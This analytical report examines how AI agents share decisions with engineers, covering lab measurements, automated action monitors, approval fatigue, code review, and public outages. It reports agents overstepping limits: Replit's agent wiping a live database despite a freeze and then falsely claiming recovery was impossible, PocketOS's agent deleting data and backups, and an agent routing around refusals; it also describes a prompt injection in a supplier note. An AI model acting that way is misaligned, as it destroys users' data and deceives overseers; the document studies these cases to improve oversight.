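Epoch AI rated 62 tasks at leading laboratories. According to Globaia's summary of the ratings, AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it, generating training data and launching training runs. Choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and allocating computing power are all at level 1. Epoch AI presents the ratings as a subjective first attempt, but they agree with the laboratories' own descriptions. People at Anthropic choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. People at OpenAI set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

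An earlier study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), drew on an August 2025 survey of 132 of the company's engineers and researchers, interviews with 53 people, and records of how staff used Claude Code. It concluded that AI was radically changing developers' work, which caused both hope and concern. But most of the company's work was still at the "assists" level that month, so the tasks its engineers kept then are a poor guide to what they keep now.

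In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of a research project in which people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules before the agents started, and the agents designed every experiment. The problem, an open one in AI safety, was how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, although their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

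Those scoring rules served the same purpose as the weights in the shop's comparison of designs, but few architecture decisions come with a ready-made score.

Anthropic also tested models' judgement in the middle of an investigation. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher working with Claude had gone off course, for example while trying to find out why a training run kept crashing. Several models were given the session up to that moment and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which was also shown how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51 per cent of comparisons and the newer Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent.

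These were all moments when the researcher had chosen poorly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If $q$ is the share of moments at which a researcher is about to choose poorly, the model's suggestion is better in a share of

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1 - q)$$

of all moments. This exceeds one half only if $q$ is above 0.68. If researchers choose poorly one time in five, the model has the better idea 29 per cent of the time. The estimate is rough, partly because nobody carried out the models' suggestions to see where they would have led. Still, it supports asking a model for a second opinion when an investigation has stalled, and gives no support for letting the model overrule the researcher throughout.

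### Interventions during a task

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people choose the tasks, and the system carries them out and makes the smaller choices within them.

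People also step in while the work is under way. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI doesn't say what these interventions were. A researcher may have corrected an error, supplied a missing permission or chosen between two designs, and only the last would show that people had kept a design decision. The figure also doesn't show whether the agent would have failed without the interventions, so some may have been unnecessary.

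Anthropic and OpenAI define success differently, so their success rates aren't comparable. Anthropic counts a coding session as a success only if it needed no corrections. By May 2026, Claude met that standard in 76 per cent of Anthropic's most open-ended sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another Claude. OpenAI's successes include tasks in which people intervened, some of which would presumably fail Anthropic's test.

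OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction. That fits the claim that people set priorities, but it is weak evidence because a decision takes few tokens to state. An agent can choose microservices in one sentence and then write fifty thousand lines of code to implement them.

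How much work OpenAI gives to agents is easier to establish. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this measures the work given to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that is more than $150,000 per person, so a company like the shop couldn't simply copy the arrangement.

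### Failures inside the laboratories

Both companies describe agents tracing failures in the companies' own systems. In Anthropic's main example, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than access to the cluster and some pasted text. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one environment setting at a time and found that a single obscure debugging flag triggered the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with an estimated two to three days for a person.

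The engineer decided that the incident needed investigating and gave Claude access. Claude chose the tests and settled on the cause. Anthropic doesn't say who decided to apply the fix to the other jobs, which would be the decision with the widest effects. Testing settings on live jobs suits training clusters better than it would suit the shop's payment servers, because a failed test on payments loses orders, while another training crash wastes only computing time. Anthropic picked this one success as an illustration, so it can't show how often Claude names the wrong cause.

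Claude also makes repairs that people had put off. In April 2026 it shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years.

Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it is merged. A retrospective analysis found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate alongside that result. A team deciding whether this review may block a release would need both numbers, because a reviewer that objected to every change would have caught all of the bugs.

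At OpenAI, the evidence is more indirect. Attendance at the office hours that teams held to help researchers with failed experiments fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main channel for technical help also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took up the questions. Researchers apparently take these problems to agents first. This shows that they prefer agents or find them quicker, but the evidence that agents "excel" at such troubleshooting is limited to colleagues' anecdotes. One Anthropic employee described a drawback of this habit, realising on days when everything breaks that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

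### Permission for a billion actions

These agents take too many steps for people to approve each one. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. According to Mint, an automated monitor checks every action before it runs. The monitor blocked one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 actions that month and almost 700 a day. Globaia reports that people review each blocked action within a week. A separate system reads the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated checks, and about 50 of those reach a person.

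People at Anthropic therefore decide in advance which kinds of action to stop, much as the shop's operations team did with its rollback rule. The first monitor checks for fast, irreversible harm, such as an agent copying the numbers that make up a trained model. The second checks for slower signs of misbehaviour. But neither would flag an agent for putting a service boundary in the wrong place. Catching that mistake depends on code review, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck.

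### What outsiders have been able to check

Both companies attract more customers if their agents appear capable, so admissions that make the agents look less capable, such as OpenAI's report of frequent interventions or Anthropic's caution about lines of code, are more credible than the reported gains.

Staff estimates are among the weakest evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with using no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found problems with an earlier staff survey. Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one, and METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options.

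A company's assessment of itself can also be too reassuring. Anthropic estimated that its overall progress would double only if AI raised productivity about ten times more than it did. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that overall progress would double once people worked about five times as fast. A company that wants to look both productive and safe has reasons to report that AI makes its engineers much more productive but speeds up AI progress only a little.

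From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic with access to its internal data, staff and test scores for unreleased models. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Most of AI's contribution came from helping researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, which fits the division the laboratories describe.

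However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal. Anthropic also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and, Ghaffary reports, to give them access comparable to its own employees'. With that access, an evaluator could sample the tasks that Claude "led" and trace who made each important choice.

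## Whether human approval works as a check

People make the final decision on much of what agents do, both at the AI laboratories and in the online shop. Suppose that at 15:05, when the payment release is too old for automatic rollback, the agent asks the on-call engineer for permission to roll it back. If the engineer clicks "Approve" without reviewing the request, the agent has in effect made the decision, even though the shop's records show that a human did.

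To make the decision themselves, the engineer needs time to examine the request, evidence that would look different if the agent were wrong, the skill to interpret that evidence, and the power to refuse. Response times for the old and new versions, shown side by side, are an example of such evidence. A manager who blames engineers for every minute of a longer outage makes it harder for them to refuse.

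The agent's design can further weaken human approval as a check. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, one interviewee refused several requests and saw the agent carry on another way. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set. Agents are designed to look for alternatives. This is useful if a person objects only to one command, but it defeats the refusal if they object to the whole idea.

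### Accepting the agent's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong suggestion or to overlook a problem the machine didn't report. In the payment outage, an engineer might approve a database restart because the agent attributed the outage to the database, or never check memory because the report doesn't mention it. The habit persists because the suggestion is usually right and checking takes effort.

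*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as an engineer in an outage nearly always is. It also cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure.

Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which explanations made people rely on AI too much unless they made its answer easier to check. In another study it cites, a display that helped people find errors in agents' records faster also gave them false confidence. A fluent account of how the cache filled the memory may persuade the engineer without giving them anything to test, whereas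 a memory graph for each server lets them check the claim in seconds.

### Consent by routine

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of the agent's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so that rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

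Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because most testers missed the command even when they were fresh. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the shop's engineer would. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check. But even a large correction would leave the testers far below the threshold in the earlier cost example, where an engineer had to catch 79 per cent of wrong actions for approval to be worth its cost when mistakes were expensive.

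Developers report similar habits. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running privileged commands or reading secret files, without close review. So did 61 per cent of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. The share was 70 per cent among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43 per cent among those who didn't. This difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how many actions they approve. The sample isn't representative and people may misremember what they approved, but warning engineers about the danger doesn't seem to be enough.

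*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that human review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to take all actions without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

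### Harmless steps with a harmful result

Careful review of each request can still fail when the harm comes from a combination of steps. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv, which it then asks permission to send. The auditor is an approved recipient, sending files is allowed, and the file name is unremarkable. The request is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

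In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (2026), Huang attributes this to a mismatch of levels. People express what they want as a task, systems ask for permission for each operation, and the harm appears in the outcome. An approval record might show "forty-seven green lights" without showing what the approved operations lead to.

Architecture can drift in the same way. The shop's agent might ask to let checkout read one table in the payment database, then to add a column that checkout needs, then to let a refund report use the same table. An engineer could sensibly approve each request. Together, they leave two services sharing a database, so the payment team can no longer change how it stores its data without asking the checkout team, and the shop has lost most of what it gained by splitting the services.

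### Cognitive debt

People who approve an agent's choices may also lose their understanding of the system they are responsible for. A participant in van Heesch and colleagues' focus group called this cognitive debt, by analogy with technical debt, which is the future work a team takes on when it chooses a quick solution. Van Heesch and colleagues suggest three ways that cognitive debt builds up.

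People may accept a plausible decision without understanding the reasons for it, especially if the possible damage seems limited. They may consider the decision too briefly to remember it. Or they may approve out of routine, which the researchers call "fly-by approval" and compare to dismissing cookie banners. These problems need different remedies, because a well-written architecture decision record (ADR) can supply missing reasons but doesn't help an engineer who approves it without reading it.

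The debt causes problems when a later decision depends on the earlier ones. An engineer who approved three retries without thinking about them won't suspect them during the payment outage. Van Heesch and colleagues offer the mechanisms as an interpretation of the discussion and didn't measure them. The closest measurement is the experiment with Aporia, in which programmers described their programs' behaviour more accurately when they first had to answer the tool's questions about it.

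Some of this debt is reasonable, since nobody needs to understand how a well-contained component works inside until a failure spreads beyond it, as the payment failure did.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay mainly about people who run industrial plants. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate every task they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers can't automate, and also have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

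Taking over from the machine requires more skill than routine operation, because people take over when something unusual has gone wrong. But operators keep their skills through practice, and the machine now does the routine work that gave them that practice. Watching the machine is a poor substitute, since even motivated people can't stay alert for much more than half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the machine makes the decisions because it can weigh more information than a person, the person can't check them as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs people to step in, may require the greatest investment in training them.

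Her argument applies closely to incident response. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents did far better on easy faults than on hard ones. If agents handle the wrong port numbers and missing passwords, engineers will mostly see hard incidents like the payment outage, and they will no longer get the easy cases they used to learn from. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, an advantage their successors would lack. Van Heesch and colleagues' participants saw something similar among junior developers, who ask the AI instead of an experienced colleague.

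Software engineers have some advantages over plant operators. They can replay a failure afterwards, read the code, and question the agent about its reasoning. An architect also has days to study a design, so the argument is weaker for architecture decisions than for outages.

### Evidence of skill loss among engineers

The best evidence so far is a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, though it measured learning rather than the loss of an existing skill. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming by prompt, reports that 52 mostly junior engineers did exercises with the Python library Trio, with or without AI. Those with AI finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be chance, and scored 17 percentage points lower on a comprehension quiz immediately afterwards. Four who delegated heavily averaged below 40 per cent, while five who asked for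 explanations averaged above 65 per cent. This suggests that how people use AI matters, but these groups are tiny. The result goes against Anthropic's commercial interest, which makes it more credible.

Engineers surveyed in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) reported that with AI they less often break a large problem into parts before coding, step through code with a debugger, or read documentation. An engineer would need much the same skills to check an agent's diagnosis. The paper leaves open whether breaking problems into parts is still an important skill for someone who directs AI. Engineers also do more of what Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, call supervisory engineering work: directing, evaluating and correcting AI output. They may be improving at this work while their debugging skills decline.

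Nobody has yet shown that experienced engineers lose skills because of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence in software as limited to industry data and self-reports. The most direct evidence it discusses comes from medicine, where experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies before AI assistance became routine and 22.4 per cent afterwards. Critics object that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study covered only nineteen doctors. Participants in the focus group partly agreed that architectural thinking is less at risk than programming, because architecture has always depended on judgement. That may be true, but architects probably learn to judge what can fail partly by building and repairing systems.

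### More changes than people can read

A skilled reviewer also needs enough time. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He, Agarwal and colleagues studied a mid-sized software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that is normally reviewed before developers merge it into the official code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

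By April 2026, active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. Using strict controls for everything else that changed at the company, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the monthly rate by 1.46. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

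| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. People could evidently do only a fairly fixed amount of careful review, and the company met the extra demand with automated reviews and quick approvals. Wu and colleagues' respondents reported the same pressure, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents.

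Agent-written code doesn't always get less human attention. At this company, a pull request labelled as AI-written was as likely to get a human review as another by the same author in the same month. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a median gap of 8.1 percentage points between AI and other pull requests in open-source AI projects, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. The company's overall decline in human review is probably due more to volume than to special trust in AI.

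Despite the thinner review, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers should have had to undo more changes if the lost reviews had been stopping many obviously broken ones. The merge rate is less informative, because a more lenient reviewer merges more. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, though the unmerged share rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

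Flat revert rates don't show that the code is as good as before. The same share of a growing total still means more failures, and reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level. Developers also revert only what they notice and can still remove, so they may never revert a design mistake that other programs already depend on, such as badly placed gift-card balances. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or maintainability. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, but they couldn't tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. They found no rise in quick follow-up fixes after AI-written changes.

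### The case for ending human code review

If reviewers can't keep up and reverts don't increase, a team might conclude that it doesn't need the reviewers. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should leave the inspection of routine changes to agents. He presents no new data but draws on decades of research into what human review achieves.

Code reviewers' comments mostly concern style, small improvements and questions about intent, and a study at Microsoft concluded that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical kind. Developers at large organisations nevertheless spend 10 to 15 per cent of their working hours on review, and a change can wait more than a day for a response. An AI agent can read the complete files, the tests and the history of each function, propose a repair and run the tests at any hour.

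Monperrus considers it a dead end to have agents write code and people review it. He argues that people approve the code because it looks plausible, the tests pass, and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Review then delays every change and only appears to provide assurance. The findings on routine consent and the company's silent approvals support this argument.

He would still have people decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and the reviewing agents would call them in when uncertain. He answers the objection that agents can't judge whether a change fits the long-term design by arguing that line-by-line review never did this reliably either. He wants teams to judge architecture in design reviews and ADRs.

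This is largely right about where architects should focus, but it depends on architecture decisions being labelled as such when they reach review. The gift-card feature would look like an ordinary small change, and rules that automatically send structural changes to a person would catch only some of them.

The Microsoft study also gives a reason to keep human review. Monperrus reports that it found the main value of review to be sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable. He proposes that agents write explanations on demand instead, and he accepts that teams would need pair programming or mentoring to replace the conversations they lose. But an explanation that nobody reads doesn't reduce cognitive debt. A team that drops human review because it finds few bugs may lose the shared knowledge and maintainability that review provided.

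### When the reviewer has the same blind spot

Replacing people with a reviewing agent works best if that agent makes different mistakes from the one that wrote the code. Suppose the writing agent misses a share $m_1$ of defects when it checks its own work, the reviewing agent misses a share $m_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The share that gets past both is

$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

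If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of defects and their errors are unrelated, 1 per cent of defects get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent do. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot would help little.

Monperrus concedes that agents from one model family may share blind spots. He recommends specialised models for security and, more generally, several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models. That should help when the errors come from training, but not when every model lacks the same fact. If nobody has written down that the finance team must be able to audit gift-card balances, five models from five companies can all approve a design that makes auditing impossible. All five may be confident, so the instruction to call a person when uncertain may not bring anyone in. Monperrus doesn't measure how often writing and reviewing agents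 miss the same defects, so the size of the problem is unknown.

People don't automatically provide an independent check either. In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0 per cent). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed (5 per cent), compared with 15 per cent of the commands it blocked. Adding the testers would have raised the total to only 89.6 per cent. The shop's finance manager could add much more to a review of the gift-card design because they have information that the agents lack. An engineer who reads only the agent's summary gives up much of the advantage of having separate information.

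### Designs that give people something to decide

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better evidence improves approval decisions. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's rules. The volunteers were split evenly among four displays, with 20 people using each.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
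|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more evidence. Stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped further. The adjusted difference from the full log was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Neither display did better than the other when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

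The participants also had an unusual advantage because half the requests were bad. They caught 45 per cent of the bad ones even with the plainest display, far more than Anthropic's testers, who faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones. The tasks differ, but rarity probably explains some of the gap, so a company that adopts the best display shouldn't expect its engineers to catch three quarters of mistakes. Someone also has to work out the consequence correctly. The researchers' monitoring program detected 89.2 per cent of violations, and a reviewer would get no warning of the rest.

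Another approach is to ask people less often, about larger choices. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents but only 3 per cent of its requests for single actions. They engage more with plans, though the figures don't show whether they reject the right ones. Anthropic's auto mode uses an automatic check for single actions and asks the user if the check keeps blocking the agent. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to the modes, and a model graded the harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

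For the shop, this could mean approving a plan to add gift cards, including where the balances go, and then letting the agent edit and test without interruption. The approval should lapse if the agent departs from the plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 per cent wanted it to check in when instructions are ambiguous.

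Neither design preserves the skill reviewers need. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or training them on simulators. A participant in the focus group made a similar point about pilots, who must fly some hours without autopilot. About half of Wu and colleagues' respondents already choose to work without an agent when they want to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes building learning back into work with agents, but no one has yet measured how much practice is enough. The shop could test this by injecting a fault into a test system every month and having an engineer trace it without the agent. If engineers take longer to find the cause over the year, the shop will know its approvals are becoming a weaker check.

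## Outages that followed an agent's decision

A weak approval process does the most damage when an agent can delete something that customers depend on. In three cases that became public between July 2025 and April 2026, an agent with access to a live system deleted a database or the environment a service ran in. The accounts come from unnamed employees, the founders who lost the data, and companies that sell such agents, so they differ about the cause and leave out some details.

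### Kiro and the AWS cost tool

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched a coding agent called Kiro in July 2025. In mid-December, AWS Cost Explorer, which lets customers track their cloud spending, failed for 13 hours in parts of mainland China.

The fullest account is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published in February 2026. Four people familiar with the incident told the paper that engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without stepping in. Neither side has said what the issue was. Rebuilding an environment is a normal way to clear a fault from a test system, so Kiro may have chosen a remedy that would have been reasonable there but was wrong for this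 system.

Employees told the Financial Times that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. Normally a second person would have had to approve the change, but the engineers didn't require that here. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026) describes the usual rule as sign-off from two people.

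In a rebuttal published the next day, Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon had already told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

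Amazon and the employees disagree about which factor to call the cause, but their accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. In its rebuttal, Amazon doesn't deny that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and nothing in the employees' account rules out a misconfigured role. Under Zhao and colleagues' definition, both the misconfigured role and the decision to let an agent work unattended on a live system are root causes, because AWS could have changed either beforehand.

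Amazon's explanation is also incomplete. Broad permissions explain why the agent was able to carry out the deletion, but not why the 
authorisation request, which makes the agent ask first, didn't stop it. Somebody may have switched the requests off, which would mean the engineers had handed over the decision in advance. Or somebody may have approved the deletion without realising what it would do, so that a person formally made the decision. The published accounts don't establish which happened.

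They don't describe how engineers restored the service either. Afterwards, AWS introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access. If colleagues review who gets access, they might catch another misconfigured role, but they would see a planned deletion only if they also review individual changes.

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Amazon sells Kiro to customers. Some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were sceptical of AI tools, and the company wanted 80 per cent of its developers to code with AI at least once a week.

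### The earlier Amazon case

Several employees told the Financial Times that this was the second disruption in recent months to involve one of Amazon's AI tools. Three of them said the earlier one involved Amazon Q Developer, a chatbot that helps engineers write code. The engineers hadn't required a second person's approval in that case either.

Amazon told the newspaper that both incidents were user error and that the earlier one didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". In its later rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event did happen, but elsewhere in Amazon.

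Nobody has published what the engineer asked for, what the tool did, how long the disruption lasted or how it ended. The case is evidence that the December outage wasn't the only one at Amazon to involve an AI tool, but it isn't evidence of what the tool contributed.

### Two deleted databases

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs applications for people who may not write code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. By his public account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies.

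The agent could do this because it worked directly on the live database. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and no software enforced it. The agent then told Lemkin the data couldn't be recovered. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, accepted that the deletion should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones automatically and offer a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything.

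The second deletion was at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* reports that founder Jeremy Crane wrote in April 2026 that an agent had deleted the company's production database in nine seconds. The agent, running in Cursor on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job when it found a credential mismatch (a problem with the keys or passwords one system uses to reach another) and tried to fix it without asking.

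The agent's access covered the backups as well as the database, and the deletion left no usable copy. No person or program stopped the command. PocketOS was down for more than 30 hours, and IBTimes UK doesn't explain how the company recovered. Crane blamed the agent, which he said had misjudged its task and acted with too much autonomy, but other commentators couldn't rule out user error. Crane published recommendations for improving agents, but the article mentions no new rule at PocketOS or Cursor.

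Much of the publicity concerned a message in which the agent wrote that it had violated "every principle" it was given. The message is weak evidence of why the agent deleted the database, because a model explaining a disaster writes an account that fits the conversation, such as a confession when the user is angry. A log of the commands the agent ran and the error messages it received would be better evidence.

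### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

Amazon denies the most widely reported rule to come out of these incidents. In early March 2026, its shopping site failed several times within a week. In the worst outage, customers couldn't pay, see prices or open their accounts for nearly six hours. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 22,000 users complained to the outage tracker Downdetector.

Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the infrastructure for Amazon's site, called engineers to a meeting. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes his briefing note, which described a "trend of incidents" and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The article also reports that, according to the note, a more senior engineer had to sign off any AI-assisted change by a junior or mid-level engineer. The Decoder's *Amazon makes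 senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* presents this as a new requirement.

Amazon replied that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon updated its internal guidance afterwards.

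The documents are not fully consistent with this denial. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that someone deleted the reference to generative AI from the briefing document before the meeting. The document had traced the pattern of incidents back to the third quarter of 2025. Treadwell also told staff that the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. However, AI was only one possible cause. Engineers had told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents each day because of job cuts, a claim Amazon disputes.

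NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 Amazon systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers had to get two reviews and document a change before deploying it. As described, the rule applies whether or not AI helped write the change. Amazon could therefore have tightened its approvals and still truthfully denied introducing a new rule for AI.

The sign-off rule is probably not in force today, if it ever was. A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June unless Amazon extended it. In October 2026 the company revised its guidelines for software engineers. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) emphasizes outcomes rather than which tools engineers use. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that under the guidelines, engineers should document where AI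 doesn't help and managers should not treat lines of code as a target, but it mentions no sign-off by seniority. Treadwell's note most likely described a temporary measure, or an existing practice, that never became company policy.

Such a rule may also not have helped much. In the wiki incident, an engineer acted on bad advice, and people might not have labelled the result an AI-assisted change. To catch the mistake, the senior engineer would have needed to know that the wiki was out of date. In the Cost Explorer case, the engineers apparently bypassed an approval that was already customary.

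### What a person with the same access could have done

Amazon's main defence is that the December outage could have happened without AI. Gizmodo agrees that a person could have made the same error, but notes that no person did in this case. Both statements are true. The table applies them to the cases that have enough detail, and its last two columns are interpretations.

| Case | Could a person have done the same? | What the agent added | A limit that would have stopped either |
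|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, December 2025 | Yes, with the same role | The choice to delete and rebuild | A role that can't delete a live environment |
| Replit, July 2025 | Yes, with the same database access | A change made against an explicit instruction, then a false report that recovery was impossible | Separate development and live databases |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Yes, with the same credentials | A repair that nobody had requested | Credentials that can't delete data, and backups under a separate account |
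| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | Yes, by reading the old wiki page | Advice that may have concealed how old its source was | A trial on a small part of the site |

The limits in the last column all work without anyone having to predict what an agent will decide, which is a good reason to start with them. But Amazon's argument that a person could have done the same thing is not enough to support its case, because a misconfigured role explains why a deletion was possible, not why anyone carried it out. Engineers at many companies have permission to destroy a live system, and employers accept the risk because they expect an engineer to hesitate before deleting something that customers are using. When an agent inherits those permissions, the company trusts it equally without checking whether it hesitates in the same situations. Replit's agent didn't, whereas a colleague told about a freeze an hour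 earlier would rarely wipe the database.

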